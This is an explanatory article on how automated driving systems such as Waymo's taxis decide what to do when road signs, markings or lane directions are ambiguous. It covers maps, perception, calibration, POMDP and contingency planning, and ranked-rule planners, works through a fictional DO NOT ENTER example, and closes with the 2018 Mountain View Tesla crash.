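# How self-driving cars decide when road signs, markings or lane directions are unclear

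## How a self-driving car works out where it may drive

A self-driving car has hardware and software that do all of the driving, within limits its maker sets, without a human needing to watch. Engineers call this hardware and software an automated driving system (ADS). Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities.

Like a human driver, a self-driving car must work out where the lanes are, which way traffic runs in each, and who must give way. Road authorities supply that information through traffic control devices. The Federal Highway Administration's *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), part of the US national road manual, uses the term for any sign, signal, marking, cone or similar device whose main purpose is to give road users a rule, a warning or guidance. But paint wears off, crews set out cones across old arrows, and police officers wave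 cars through red lights. The software must use this evidence to decide whether to stop, creep forward or proceed.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

Many cars on sale steer and brake by themselves but are not self-driving in this sense. The usual standard is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels of automation. Level 0 has no automation. At Levels 1 and 2, known as driver assistance, the system steers, controls the speed or does both, while a human driver must supervise and stays responsible. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. At Level 3, a person in the car may look away from the road but must take over when the system alerts them. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, but it works only under set conditions, such as within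 one mapped city. Level 5 has no such limits. Waymo's taxis are at Level 4.

An SAE level describes the role that the designers gave the human, regardless of what the human does. A driver who neglects to watch the road while cruise control is on is still the driver under the SAE standard. If a car steers along a stray painted line, the driver is expected to catch the error at Level 2, but at Level 4 it counts as the system's failure.

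### One approach to a junction

According to Waymo (2021), any fully autonomous system has to determine where it is and where it is going, detect what is around it, predict what other people will do, plan, and drive. Suppose a driverless taxi is heading north on a two-way street, and its route turns left at the next junction, which has traffic lights.

A self-driving car first needs to know exactly where it is. Satellite positioning works poorly in tunnels and between tall buildings, so Waymo locates the car by comparing live sensor data with a stored map. According to Waymo (2020), staff make the map beforehand by manually driving sensor-equipped cars down every street, and the recordings are turned into a detailed model that includes lane lines, signals, stop signs, crosswalks and speed limits.

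Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the strengths of the taxi's three main kinds of sensor. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses to capture the three-dimensional shape of the street. Cameras read signs and detect the colour of traffic lights. Radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Only the cameras detect colour, so glare or a dirty lens degrades the information that conveys most of the rules.

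Perception is the software that turns this sensor data into lanes, signs, signals and road users. For the taxi, it might detect a green light, an oncoming car 40 metres away and a pedestrian at the kerb. The system then matches the scene to its lane graph, a map of lanes as connected segments, each with a permitted direction and its own rules. Lanelet2 is one published format for such graphs. According to *Behavior-Semantic Scenery Description (BSSD) of Road Networks for Automated Driving* (2022), the traffic rules stay constant within each Lanelet2 segment, and links tie the segment to the signs or lights that govern it. The taxi's left turn would be one short curved segment linked to the traffic light. The same paper reports that the format holds no information about driving in a lane against its intended direction, which a car needs when it overtakes.

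Some developers do without the detailed geometry of a high-definition map but still keep a graph. The design in *A perception centred self-driving system without HD Maps* (2020) stores each lane's direction, the lines on both sides, the neighbouring lanes, the speed limit and the lane's status (normal, under maintenance, or closed at certain hours).

The software uses the graph to work out where a path may run. The driving software described in *One Stack to Rule them All* (2024) uses the lanes and their rules to build a "driving area", a polygon that limits its search for a path. The area can also include the neighbouring lane if the rules allow a lane change there. An error about a lane's direction makes this polygon wrong, and every later step then looks for a good path inside it.

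Next, the taxi needs a forecast for each possible move by the oncoming car, which may continue straight, turn or brake. The map also helps with prediction. In an example from Waymo's 2020 account, the taxi senses another vehicle that may cut across its path, and the taxi's map shows a stop sign for that vehicle. If the vehicle is coming too fast to stop, the taxi can react early.

The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, now compares waiting at the line, edging into the junction and turning ahead of the oncoming car. It scores each option with a cost function, a formula that weighs danger, rule-breaking, delay and discomfort. The next section works through such a calculation. Control software converts the path with the best score into steering, throttle and braking. The cycle repeats with new sensor data many times before the taxi clears the junction.

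### Separate modules or one network

In a modular design, engineers build perception, prediction and planning as separate programs that pass readable results to each other. An end-to-end model is one trained network that maps sensor data to a driving path, without a hand-written planner in between. The choice matters most after a failure. If a modular car drives past a row of cones, its engineers can check the intermediate results to see whether perception missed the cones or the planner gave them too little weight. A pure end-to-end model may not produce such results.

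Waymo's current software is a hybrid of end-to-end and modular design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model, trained on both images and text, that interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do, maps the road and proposes paths for the car. Engineers train all these parts together, as in an end-to-end design, but the system still produces explicit objects and lanes that other software can inspect. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* likens Waymo's vision-language component to how Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their own systems, and treats the fast component as an additional module tuned for speed and accuracy.

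A separate layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo presents this check as its answer to the black-box problem, and it surely catches some bad paths. But the checker is also partly a trained system, and Waymo says some of its signals come from the same decoder that proposes the paths. The checker could therefore approve a path based on a misreading of the lane's direction.

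### Reading the direction of a lane

Before it turns, the taxi must determine the direction of every lane on the cross street. It starts with a map prior, which is what the system expects of the road based on its stored map, before it uses sensor data. Waymo's software treats the map as an input alongside the sensors and compares the two as the car drives. When the differences suggest that the road has changed, the car can reroute and alert the rest of the fleet.

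A self-driving car can also use painted lines to work out where it may drive. Under the Federal Highway Administration's *Markings* (2023), yellow lines in the United States separate traffic moving in opposite directions, and white lines separate traffic moving the same way. Yellow also marks the left edge of a one-way street, and white marks the right edge of the roadway. On an ordinary street, a yellow line to the car's right therefore suggests that it is on the wrong side. Some roads also have red reflectors that face drivers entering the wrong way.

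Line colour does not always show which way a lane runs. A reversible lane, which may carry traffic one way in the morning and the other way in the evening, has a broken double yellow line on both sides because each line serves as the centre line for part of the day. The agency also requires signs or overhead lane signals there. The US driving rules in *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models handle regional differences in driving, require following those signs and signals rather than assuming the direction from memory. A car with a stored map would therefore have to follow a live signal over the direction on its map.

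Painted arrows and signs such as DO NOT ENTER show which way traffic may go. Where they are missing, a self-driving car can look for evidence in other vehicles. *Estimation and Navigation Methods with Limited Information for Autonomous Urban Driving* (2021) describes a way to infer which turns a junction permits from the cars around it. One detector tracks traffic moving along the cross street. Another finds parked cars there, discards any that move between one image and the next, and takes the lower end of each remaining shape to be the nose. It then reports whether any parked car faces left and whether any faces right. A car facing left suggests that a left turn is legal. The method takes little computation and its conclusions are often sensible, but a pickup truck is low at both ends, some people park the wrong way round, and an empty kerb gives no information.

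A moving car can also be misleading. In a video Waymo published in 2020, its car is on a San Francisco street that its map lists as one-way when another vehicle comes towards it. The software treated the other driver as going the wrong way, and slowed and adjusted its path. That was correct, but it depended on trusting the map. If the city had made the street two-way the night before, the first oncoming car would have looked the same. A steady stream of oncoming cars would be much better evidence that the map is out of date.

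Machine learning can infer the direction of lanes from the road layout as a whole. The model in *Learning a Directional Soft Lane Affordance Model for Road Scenes Using Self-Supervision* (2020) uses the drivable surface and the road markings to estimate how likely each small square of road is to belong to a lane, and which way that lane runs. One use the paper proposes is checking whether the stored map still matches the street.

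### Five kinds of ambiguity

A sign or marking may be worn, or hidden by snow or a parked lorry. The SAE standard gives the example of a Level 3 highway system that needs clear lane lines. When it meets a short stretch without them, it continues for a while using its map and the vehicle ahead. When the lines fade again for longer, it prompts the human to take over. Faded lines can be lawful. US road agencies must have a method for keeping lines reflective on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, but they may exclude streets with fewer than 6,000 vehicles a day.

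Cues may contradict each other. For example, if a crew shifts a lane half a metre and grinds off the old line, the scar left behind can shine in low sun beside the new paint, creating two plausible lane edges. Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), the California transport department's edition of the national rules, identifies such remnants as a particular concern because automated systems can misread them and position the car wrongly.

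A temporary cue may override a permanent one, as when cones close a lane whose painted arrow still points straight ahead. The ranking is clear in such cases, but recognising that it applies is difficult. Under the national manual, crews should preferably remove or cover the permanent device. For shorter and moving roadworks, however, they may leave it in view if other devices emphasise the proper path. A car will therefore meet contradictory cues even where crews have followed the manual.

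It can be unclear which lane a sign applies to. For example, a camera can easily read a speed limit sign on the strip between a highway and the slower road beside it, but the software still has to work out which road the limit applies to. Researchers treat matching signs to lanes as a separate task. According to *Reasoning to Regulate* (2026), an earlier benchmark called OpenLane-V2 linked signs to lanes but gave each sign only one label, which is not enough for a sign with several rules. A later benchmark, MapDR, tests whether models can extract each rule from a sign and match it to its lanes. The paper's own method adds written intermediate steps so that a person can see how the model arrived at the match.

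Finally, a person may direct traffic against the signals. For example, a police officer at a crash scene may wave cars through a red light, and by law the officer's directions take priority over the light. The system has to tell an officer from a bystander, tell a wave from an unrelated movement such as scratching the head, and work out which driver the wave is for. Waymo uses its vision-language model for hints about such gestures, but finds these models too slow for real-time control and weak at spatial reasoning, so the hints have to go to a faster system that drives the car.

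### Doubt about the scene and doubt about the rule

A self-driving car may have trouble telling a lane line from a scar in the pavement, or a stop sign from an advertisement. It may also detect everything in the scene correctly but have trouble determining which rule applies. These two problems often occur together, but they require different solutions.

When the scene is unclear, a better view helps. The car can slow down, creep forward until a lorry no longer blocks a sign, or wait for glare to pass. The software keeps a set of probabilities for the possible states of the scene, called a belief, which new sensor data can change. A better view may not help when it is unclear which rule applies. For example, if a crew has left a line of cones that could close either the left lane or the right, a sharper image won't show which lane is closed. Knowing local practice, observing other drivers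 or asking someone can help instead.

Sensors can't discover some local traffic rules. San Francisco, for example, has "safety zones" where passengers board buses and streetcars. When a bus has stopped near one, cars may pass it at no more than 10 mph unless a sign sets a different rule. Waymo's mapping team marks the zones on its map in advance, so the car doesn't have to identify them while driving.

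### What the US manual provides for automated vehicles

Road authorities could remove much of this ambiguity. The Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices for Streets and Highways* sets the national standards for signs, signals and markings. Its 11th edition includes a section on automated vehicles, Part 5. The edition took effect in January 2024, and states had two years to adopt it. A March 2026 revision made minor technical and editorial corrections (Federal Highway Administration, 2026) and kept Part 5.

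Part 5 is advice to road agencies. Caltrans' *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2026), California's version of its opening chapter, states that agencies need not follow the provisions. It says they exist because driving automation has a "limited ability to interpolate across gaps in traffic control device cues". The weak points include ageing signs, electronic displays that flicker in ways a camera picks up, and human flaggers at roadworks.

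The manual recommends lane lines at least six inches wide, signs that clearly belong to one lane or road, chevrons in the wedge between a highway and its exit ramp, and prompt removal of old markings at roadworks. These are modest measures, and most are good for human drivers too. The only binding rule in the chapter on devices is that machine-readable codes on signs must be invisible to the human eye. The manual does not standardise digital maps or set how well agencies must maintain their devices for automated vehicles. A car maker cannot assume that any given street follows the recommendations.

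### Stopping, and asking for help

When an automated car cannot or should not continue its trip, it goes into a minimal risk condition, which the SAE standard defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's 2026 rules, uses nearly the same words. Depending on the circumstances, the car may leave the traffic lanes first or stop where it is, so it can meet the definition while blocking a fire engine in a live lane. A wait at a red light or a pause at a confusing junction is not a minimal risk condition, because the car then continues its trip.

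Before giving up on a trip, the car can often get help. In remote assistance, people at a distance answer the car's questions or suggest a path, while the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, a distant human works the steering and brakes in real time. SAE gives an example of remote assistance in which the car is unsure what is in front of it. It stops for an object too large to drive over, and the assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to go on. Another SAE example is closer to doubt about the rules. The car meets unannounced roadworks, and the assistant gives it a new path around them.

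Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how the company's staff answer questions from its cars. A car that meets an unusual arrangement of cones may send a question about which lane they are meant to close. Staff see live camera feeds and a three-dimensional picture of what the car detects, and they can rewind the video. They can mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The car's software takes the answer into account but may reject it.

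Waymo says the people who answer its cars' questions remotely are not drivers. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that they are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators. Both descriptions are partly right, because these workers don't brake for pedestrians, but a wrong answer about traffic cones can send a car into the wrong lane. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of them were on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for roughly every 43 cars, which is too few to give each car constant attention. This staffing is enough only if few cars ask for help at once. A power cut in San Francisco tested that condition in December 2025, when cars at dark traffic lights sometimes asked for confirmation before proceeding, as Waymo told California regulators.

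### Software recalls

If a fault affects a whole fleet, the company may have to issue a recall. In the United States, a vehicle maker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, and remedy it free of charge. In a software recall, the remedy is a code change that the company can usually send wirelessly, so no car has to visit a garage. An operator that owns its fleet may have updated every vehicle before the public hears of the defect. A recall can therefore be less disruptive than the word suggests. The filings are still useful because the company must describe what its vehicles did wrong and what it changed.

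## Stop, creep forward or proceed: a worked example

The following case and its numbers are fictional. A driverless taxi is about to turn right into a street that its map lists as open in that direction. At the corner, a parked lorry half hides a sign. The camera catches part of a red disc with a white bar, the design of a DO NOT ENTER sign. If the sign applies to this street, turning would take the taxi the wrong way down a one-way street. If it applies to the car park exit next door, the turn is legal, and stopping would needlessly delay the drivers behind.

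The planner can stop and abandon the turn, creep forward for a better view, or make the turn. To choose, it needs a penalty for each outcome and the probability that the turn would take the car the wrong way.

### Combining the map with the sign

The map prior gives a probability of 0.02 that the turn is the wrong way. Of every 100 turns like this that the map lists as legal, two are illegal.

The sign reader, a part of perception, makes mistakes too. It reports DO NOT ENTER only 60% of the time when the turn is the wrong way, because of the lorry, and 3% of the time when the turn is legal.

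Bayes' rule combines the two sources. Out of 10,000 such turns, 200 are the wrong way, and the sign reader flags 120 of them. The other 9,800 are legal, and it flags 294 of those by mistake. That makes 414 flags, of which 120 are genuine, or 29%. As a formula:

P(wrong way | flag) = (0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.29

A flag is 20 times as likely on a wrong-way turn as on a legal one. A flagged turn is still probably legal, because legal turns are 49 times as common.

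### The cost of each action

Suppose a wrong-way entry carries a penalty of 1,000 units, a stop 50, and creeping 5, because creeping delays the car and puts its nose into the junction. A legal turn carries no penalty. Only the ratios matter, so multiplying every penalty by ten would not change any decision.

An action's expected loss is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. Turning immediately has an expected loss of 0.29 × 1,000, or 290, compared with 50 for stopping.

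Creeping buys a second look at the sign, which is right 95% of the time whichever way the street runs. The taxi will stop if the second look indicates a wrong-way street and turn if it doesn't. The cost has three parts:

- The creeping itself costs 5.
- The second look has a 31% chance of indicating a wrong-way street, correctly or not, and the taxi then pays 50 for stopping. That adds about 15.5.
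- There is a 1.4% chance that the street is the wrong way and the second look misses it (5% of 29%). At 1,000 units, that adds about 14.5.

The total is 35, so the taxi creeps forward.

Without the second look, the taxi's best option is to stop, which has an expected loss of 50. With it, the expected loss falls to 30, not counting any loss from creeping forward. The taxi should therefore creep forward for a second look if doing so adds less than 20. If the second look were right less than about 90% of the time, stopping would have the lower expected loss.

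If the second look indicates a legal turn, the probability of a wrong-way entry drops from 29% to 2.1%. Turning now has an expected loss of 21, compared with 50 for stopping, so the taxi turns. A third look would be better still if it provided independent evidence and added only 5 more units of loss. But a new image taken from nearly the same spot, in the same glare, tends to repeat the earlier error. Software that treats such images as independent will become overconfident.

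### Where the thresholds lie

Let p be the probability that the turn is the wrong way. The expected costs are:

- Turn: 1,000p
- Stop: 50
- Creep: 5 + 50 × [0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)] + 1,000 × 0.05p = 7.5 + 95p

Turning is the best option when 1,000p is less than 7.5 + 95p, which means p is below about 0.8%. Stopping is best when 7.5 + 95p is more than 50, which means p is above about 45%. Between those values, the taxi creeps forward. If it couldn't creep, the only threshold would be 5%, so at p = 29% it would abandon the turn.

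The thresholds are sharp, although the evidence changes gradually. If glare makes the estimate drift between 0.7% and 0.9%, the best action keeps switching between turning and creeping, and the passenger feels the car hesitate.

### A map that the software trusts too much

Suppose the developer trusts its map more and sets the prior at 0.0002, or one error in 5,000 turns. With the same sign and flag, the probability that the map is wrong is now about 0.4%. The penalty is 4 for turning, about 8 for creeping and 50 for stopping, so the taxi drives past the sign and turns.

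If the prior is accurate, this is the right policy, because about 250 flags would be false for every genuine one. A taxi that crept forward at each false flag would be a nuisance.

But suppose the city has changed some of its streets and the true error rate is still 2%. Over 10,000 turns, the taxi drives past all 414 flags and enters a street the wrong way 120 times, passing a DO NOT ENTER sign that a passenger could see. Its own estimates predict fewer than two such entries. Each time, the log shows a low risk and a planner that correctly calculated which action had the lowest expected penalty.

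An overconfident detector has a similar effect. Suppose the prior is again 2%, but a dirty lens reduces the accuracy of the second look to 75% while the software still assumes 95%. The planner calculates that creeping will cost 35, but the real figure is 97, about twice the cost of stopping. When the second look indicates a legal turn, the software calculates a remaining risk of 2.1%, but the real risk is 12%.

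### Calibration

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines a network as calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the signs it identifies with 80% confidence, it should get 80% right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated network. To calculate it, engineers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

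*The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of infrared person detection, traces the modern form of this measure to Guo and colleagues, who concluded in 2017 that deep networks are systematically overconfident. Temperature scaling, a simple remedy, divides a network's raw scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose the constant using data with known answers.

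Recent road tests show how much the choice of detector matters. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared several designs. Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of an image and then classifies them, had a calibration error of 0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain. Detectors from the YOLO family, which do both in one pass, had consistently low calibration errors, and DETR, a transformer, had the highest. The measure doesn't show whether a detector is too confident or not confident enough. If an error of 0.20 were all overconfidence, looks that the software rated at 95% would be right 75% of the time, as with the dirty lens.

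Averages also hide individual failures. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested a traffic-sign recogniser running on in-car hardware and found that the recogniser labelled a large decorative blue board as a direction sign with 89% confidence. The board had the same shape, colours and layout as the signs in the recogniser's training data.

Recalibration can't restore a poor view. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the confidence scores, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. Better scores alone would still help the taxi. If the recalibrated score showed that the second look was right only 75% of the time, the taxi would stop instead of creeping forward. According to the same paper, developers tune detection thresholds on familiar data, which doesn't guarantee any particular miss rate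 in new conditions.

Missed signs are harder to handle because, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, a missed detection has no confidence score. The planner has to allow for misses separately. In the worked example, the sign reader misses 40% of real signs. When it reports nothing, the probability of a wrong-way turn drops from 2% to 0.83%, which is almost exactly the point where turning and creeping forward are equally good choices. Software that took the lack of a report as proof that there was no sign would set that probability to zero. Some mapping networks now attach a measured uncertainty to the lane lines they draw, which gives the planner more information than the lines alone.

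### The price of stopping

The 50 units for a stop are the developer's judgement. The harm from stopping can range from almost none on an empty side street to a death if the car stops in front of a fire engine. The table shows what happens when only this number changes.

| Cost of stopping | Turn if the risk is below | Stop if the risk is above | Action at 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 8% | Stop |
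| 50 | 0.8% | 45% | Creep |
| 200 | 1.9% | 80% | Creep |

Suppose a city complains that driverless taxis block its streets, and the developer raises the penalty for stopping from 50 to 200. At a risk of 1.5%, a taxi that used to creep forward now turns at once. The taxis would block fewer streets but make some extra wrong-way entries, even though the map, the sign reader and the penalty for going the wrong way are unchanged.

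### Planning with incomplete information

The worked example is a very small partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of a situation in which the software can't observe the true state directly. Here the hidden state is whether the turn is legal. A POMDP also specifies the possible actions and their penalties, how each action changes the state, and how likely each observation is in each state. *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1998), by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, brought the method into AI planning, and papers such as *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) still cite it.

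The planner works with its belief, written b, and looks for the action a with the lowest value of:

Q(b, a) = C(b, a) + γ × Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b′)

C is the expected immediate cost. The sum covers every observation o that could follow. For each one, b′ is the belief after updating on o with Bayes' rule, and V(b′) is the lowest expected cost from then on. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 give later costs less weight. When the taxi creeps, C is 5. V is 50 if the second look indicates a wrong-way street and 21 if it indicates a legal turn. With γ at 1, the formula gives the same 35 as before.

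Because the formula includes future observations, the planner needs no special rule to make the car look before it turns whenever the benefit of looking outweighs the drawbacks. But planning this way takes a lot of computation, because each action can lead to many observations, each observation leads to a new belief, and a busy street has dozens of road users.

Fast planners therefore simplify the problem. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that samples 64 possible futures and compares nine manoeuvres over the next eight seconds. It uses a shortcut called QMDP, which assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the first action. The planner was tested on nuPlan, a simulation benchmark built from recorded traffic. On the benchmark's hard scenes with reactive traffic, it scored 84.2 with 9 milliseconds of planning time. Hi-Drive, an earlier POMDP planner, scored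 83.1 and took 503 milliseconds. These times exclude perception and the prediction of other drivers' movements.

The QMDP shortcut does badly on the taxi's problem. It gives creeping a cost of 5 + 0.29 × 50, or 19.5, because it assumes that the second look is always right. Suppose the taxi could also wait behind the lorry at a cost of 3 units and learn nothing. QMDP would give waiting a cost of 17.5, because it assumes that the taxi will find out the true situation anyway, so the taxi would wait, repeat the calculation and wait again.

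Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their planner can't fully account for deliberate information gathering. As a partial remedy, they added a reward for reducing uncertainty and tested the planner on RockSample, a standard puzzle in which a robot checks rocks with an unreliable sensor before collecting them. The planner scored 16.8 in 4 milliseconds, compared with 13.4 in 661 milliseconds for the established solver DESPOT. This result is encouraging, but the uncertainty in their driving tests was about what other road users would do, and the benchmark supplied the scene in processed form. The driving scores are therefore weak evidence of how the planner would handle doubt over which way a street runs.

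*DriveMind* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether keeping several readings of a scene helps a car drive better. Its vision-language model writes four competing descriptions, scores each against new images and gives more weight to those that fit. On 220 short simulated routes, using four descriptions instead of one raised the system's driving score from 68.5 to 81.4 and its share of successfully completed routes from 41% to 54%.

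The system improved mostly at dealing with other road users. Success at giving way rose from 30% to 70%, but success at handling traffic signs rose only from 34% to 37%, and success at junctions with traffic lights fell from 12% to 4%. This may be because the four descriptions start from manoeuvres (go straight, stop, slow down or change lane) rather than from different meanings of a sign. According to the paper, the weights show relative support and are not calibrated probabilities. A weight of 0.29 from this system therefore could not be used directly in the taxi's cost calculation.

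### Contingency plans

The taxi's plan to creep forward and then either stop or turn is a contingency plan, which has a shared first step and a separate continuation for each possible future. *CoPlanner* (2025) contrasts this with planning for a single future, which commits the car to the most likely one. The taxi's most likely future is a legal turn, at 71%, so a planner that considered only that future would turn at once, at an expected cost of 290.

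Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, review the field, including work by Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes from 2019. In the standard formulation, the planner minimises a weighted sum:

total cost = Σ (weight of branch × cost of branch)

All branches must use the same steering and speed until the car can tell them apart, since it can't act on information it doesn't have yet. Every branch must also stay safe, however small its weight, so the taxi must creep slowly enough to stop before it reaches the path of any oncoming car. The taxi carries out only the first action, then rebuilds the plan with new sensor data.

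The safety condition is the main advantage over using expected cost alone, which lets a large gain in a likely branch outweigh a disaster in an unlikely one. But it protects the car only in the futures included in the plan. If the street is closed for a parade and the planner has branches only for "legal" and "wrong way", neither continuation fits the situation.

The planner also needs a threshold for treating a question as settled, and Zheng and colleagues give 95% as an illustration. After a second look indicates a legal turn, the taxi's software puts the probability that the turn is legal at 98%, so it drops the other branch. With the dirty lens, the real probability is 88%, below the threshold, and the software should have kept that branch for longer.

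The taxi may be able to read the sign a second before it can tell whether an approaching driver will give way, but a plan with one branching point assumes that everything becomes clear at the same moment. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) allows several branching times for this reason, though the uncertainty it models is about other road users' intentions.

Contingency planning has stronger support for physical hazards than for misread signs. Zheng and colleagues found that researchers usually handle physical hazards with formal guarantees but rely heavily on testing for problems of meaning and unfamiliar scenes.

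### Limits on the probability of a collision

Some planners set a limit on risk and then choose the cheapest plan within it. This limit is called a chance constraint:

P(collision at time t) ≤ ε, for every time t in the plan

Du Toit and Burdick applied the idea to robots in *Probabilistic Collision Checking with Chance Constraints* (2011). The stricter alternative guards against every position another vehicle could occupy, which may leave the car no way forward in dense traffic. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) instead allows a small probability of breaching the safety margin.

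A developer could put the same kind of limit on the risk of a wrong-way entry. With a limit of 1%, the taxi has to stop, because turning at once carries a 29% risk and creeping forward before deciding carries a 1.4% risk. With a limit of 2%, it may creep forward. But if the second look then indicates that the turn is legal, the remaining risk is 2.1%, so a planner that applies the limit again at that point will stop the taxi instead of letting it turn.

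A chance constraint also does not account for how bad the outcome would be, so a wrong-way entry at walking pace on an empty street counts the same as one into fast traffic.

The limit is reliable only if the probabilities behind it are accurate. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, tested this by making a simulated robot's estimates overconfident or underconfident as it moved through a corridor full of pedestrians. They counted a collision when the robot came closer to a person than their combined radii. In the most crowded scene, with overconfident predictions of where people would walk, the robot's average forecast risk was below 0.1%, but it was in collision in about 5% of time steps.

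Adding extra uncertainty did not reliably make the robot safer. When Serfling and colleagues overstated the uncertainty about the pedestrians but understated the uncertainty about the robot's own position, the robot reached its goal in 95.4% of runs, though slowly. When they overstated both, success fell to 67.3% and the robot sped up. The probability had spread over such a wide area that the risk at any one spot looked small, an effect called probability dilution. A developer who overstates every uncertainty to be safe could therefore make a car drive more dangerously.

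The study checked the forecasts using the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast and what happened (1 for a collision, 0 for none). A lower score is better. The taxi with the overconfident map forecasts a 0.4% risk for turns that are the wrong way 29% of the time, which gives a score of 0.29. A forecast of 29% would score 0.21. A fleet operator could calculate the score from its logs if someone records which turns were the wrong way.

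### Ranked rules

The cost function in the worked example treats one wrong-way entry as equal to 20 stops. Many people would object to trading safety against delay at any fixed rate. A rulebook, an idea Censi and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids setting a fixed rate by ranking the rules. Each rule has a score for how badly a plan breaks it. Plan A is at least as good as plan B if, for every rule A breaks more badly than B, there is a higher-ranked rule that A breaks less badly.

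A strict ranking has an awkward consequence under uncertainty. If "do not drive against traffic" outranks "do not cause delay", even a 0.4% risk of a wrong-way entry is worse than any delay, and the taxi never turns. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, addresses this by giving each rule an acceptable level of risk. Only the excess counts:

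excess risk = max(risk − acceptable level, 0)

With an acceptable level of 1%, a 0.4% risk counts as zero. The lower-ranked rule about delay then decides, and the taxi turns.

The developer still has to choose how to measure risk, and Wongpiromsarn shows how much depends on that choice. In the paper's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on the pavement. It can keep its speed, slow gently, brake to a stop or move one metre sideways. If it keeps its speed, the chance of hitting someone is 0.1%. If it slows gently, a collision would be less severe, but the chance of one rises to 1% because some pedestrians take the slowing as an invitation to cross.

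Any of the four actions can be best, depending on the risk the developer accepts, even if the probabilities stay the same. If the developer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps its speed. With a stricter limit, it brakes or moves sideways, depending on how far it is allowed to leave its lane. If the developer considers only the worst case and accepts a moderately severe collision, the car slows gently. Creeping forward can also be risky because other people may think a slow car is giving way.

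Planning with ranked rules can be fast enough for driving if the risks can also be estimated quickly. Wongpiromsarn's *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) tested a method on a simulated motorway merge. The rules, in order of priority, were to avoid a collision, avoid forcing the car behind to brake hard, keep a three-second gap and keep the ride comfortable. The method found its final plan within 22 milliseconds, excluding the time for about 370 calls to the simulation that estimated the risks. Wongpiromsarn expects a trained network to replace those calls in practice.

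Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, used a method that needs less computation. They sorted nine families of rules into four levels (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and gave each level a much larger weight than the one below. On 150 scenarios from Waymo's public driving data, the planner took a median of 28 milliseconds per decision. On average, it kept the safety and traffic rules about as well as the recorded human drivers, but it stayed within the speed limit and on the drivable surface less often, by about two percentage points each. Because the levels are weighted rather than strictly ranked, a big enough gain in comfort or efficiency can still outweigh a breach of a safety rule, as they acknowledge.

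No single ranking of rules suits every street. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for planners with ranked rules, treats its own ranking as a baseline because different situations may call for different priorities. A rule against crossing a lane line should usually outrank a rule against delay, but perhaps not when a fire engine is waiting behind. Ranking also matters on real roads, where a failure to rank hazards properly was a factor in Waymo's 2026 recalls over closed freeway lanes.

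## Worn and misleading lane lines: the 2018 Mountain View crash and later perception tests

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X left its lane on a California freeway while steering itself and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. The car was using a driver-assistance system, so the driver was responsible for supervising it.

### The crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents. According to its report *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the Tesla was heading south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, in the second lane from the left. That lane continued along the freeway, while the leftmost lane was an exit to another highway. A gore area, a paved triangle with white lines along its sides, separated the two lanes, and the barrier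 stood inside it.

Tesla's Autosteer was keeping the car in its lane, and adaptive cruise control was controlling its speed. KQED describes the last seconds, based on the NTSB's preliminary findings. Seven seconds before the crash, the Tesla slowed slightly and began to move left while following another car. Four seconds before the crash, it stopped detecting that car, then accelerated as it entered the gore. Adaptive cruise control normally returns to its set speed when the road ahead seems clear, which would explain the acceleration. The driver neither braked nor steered. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, the forward collision warning gave no alert and the automatic emergency brakes did not activate.

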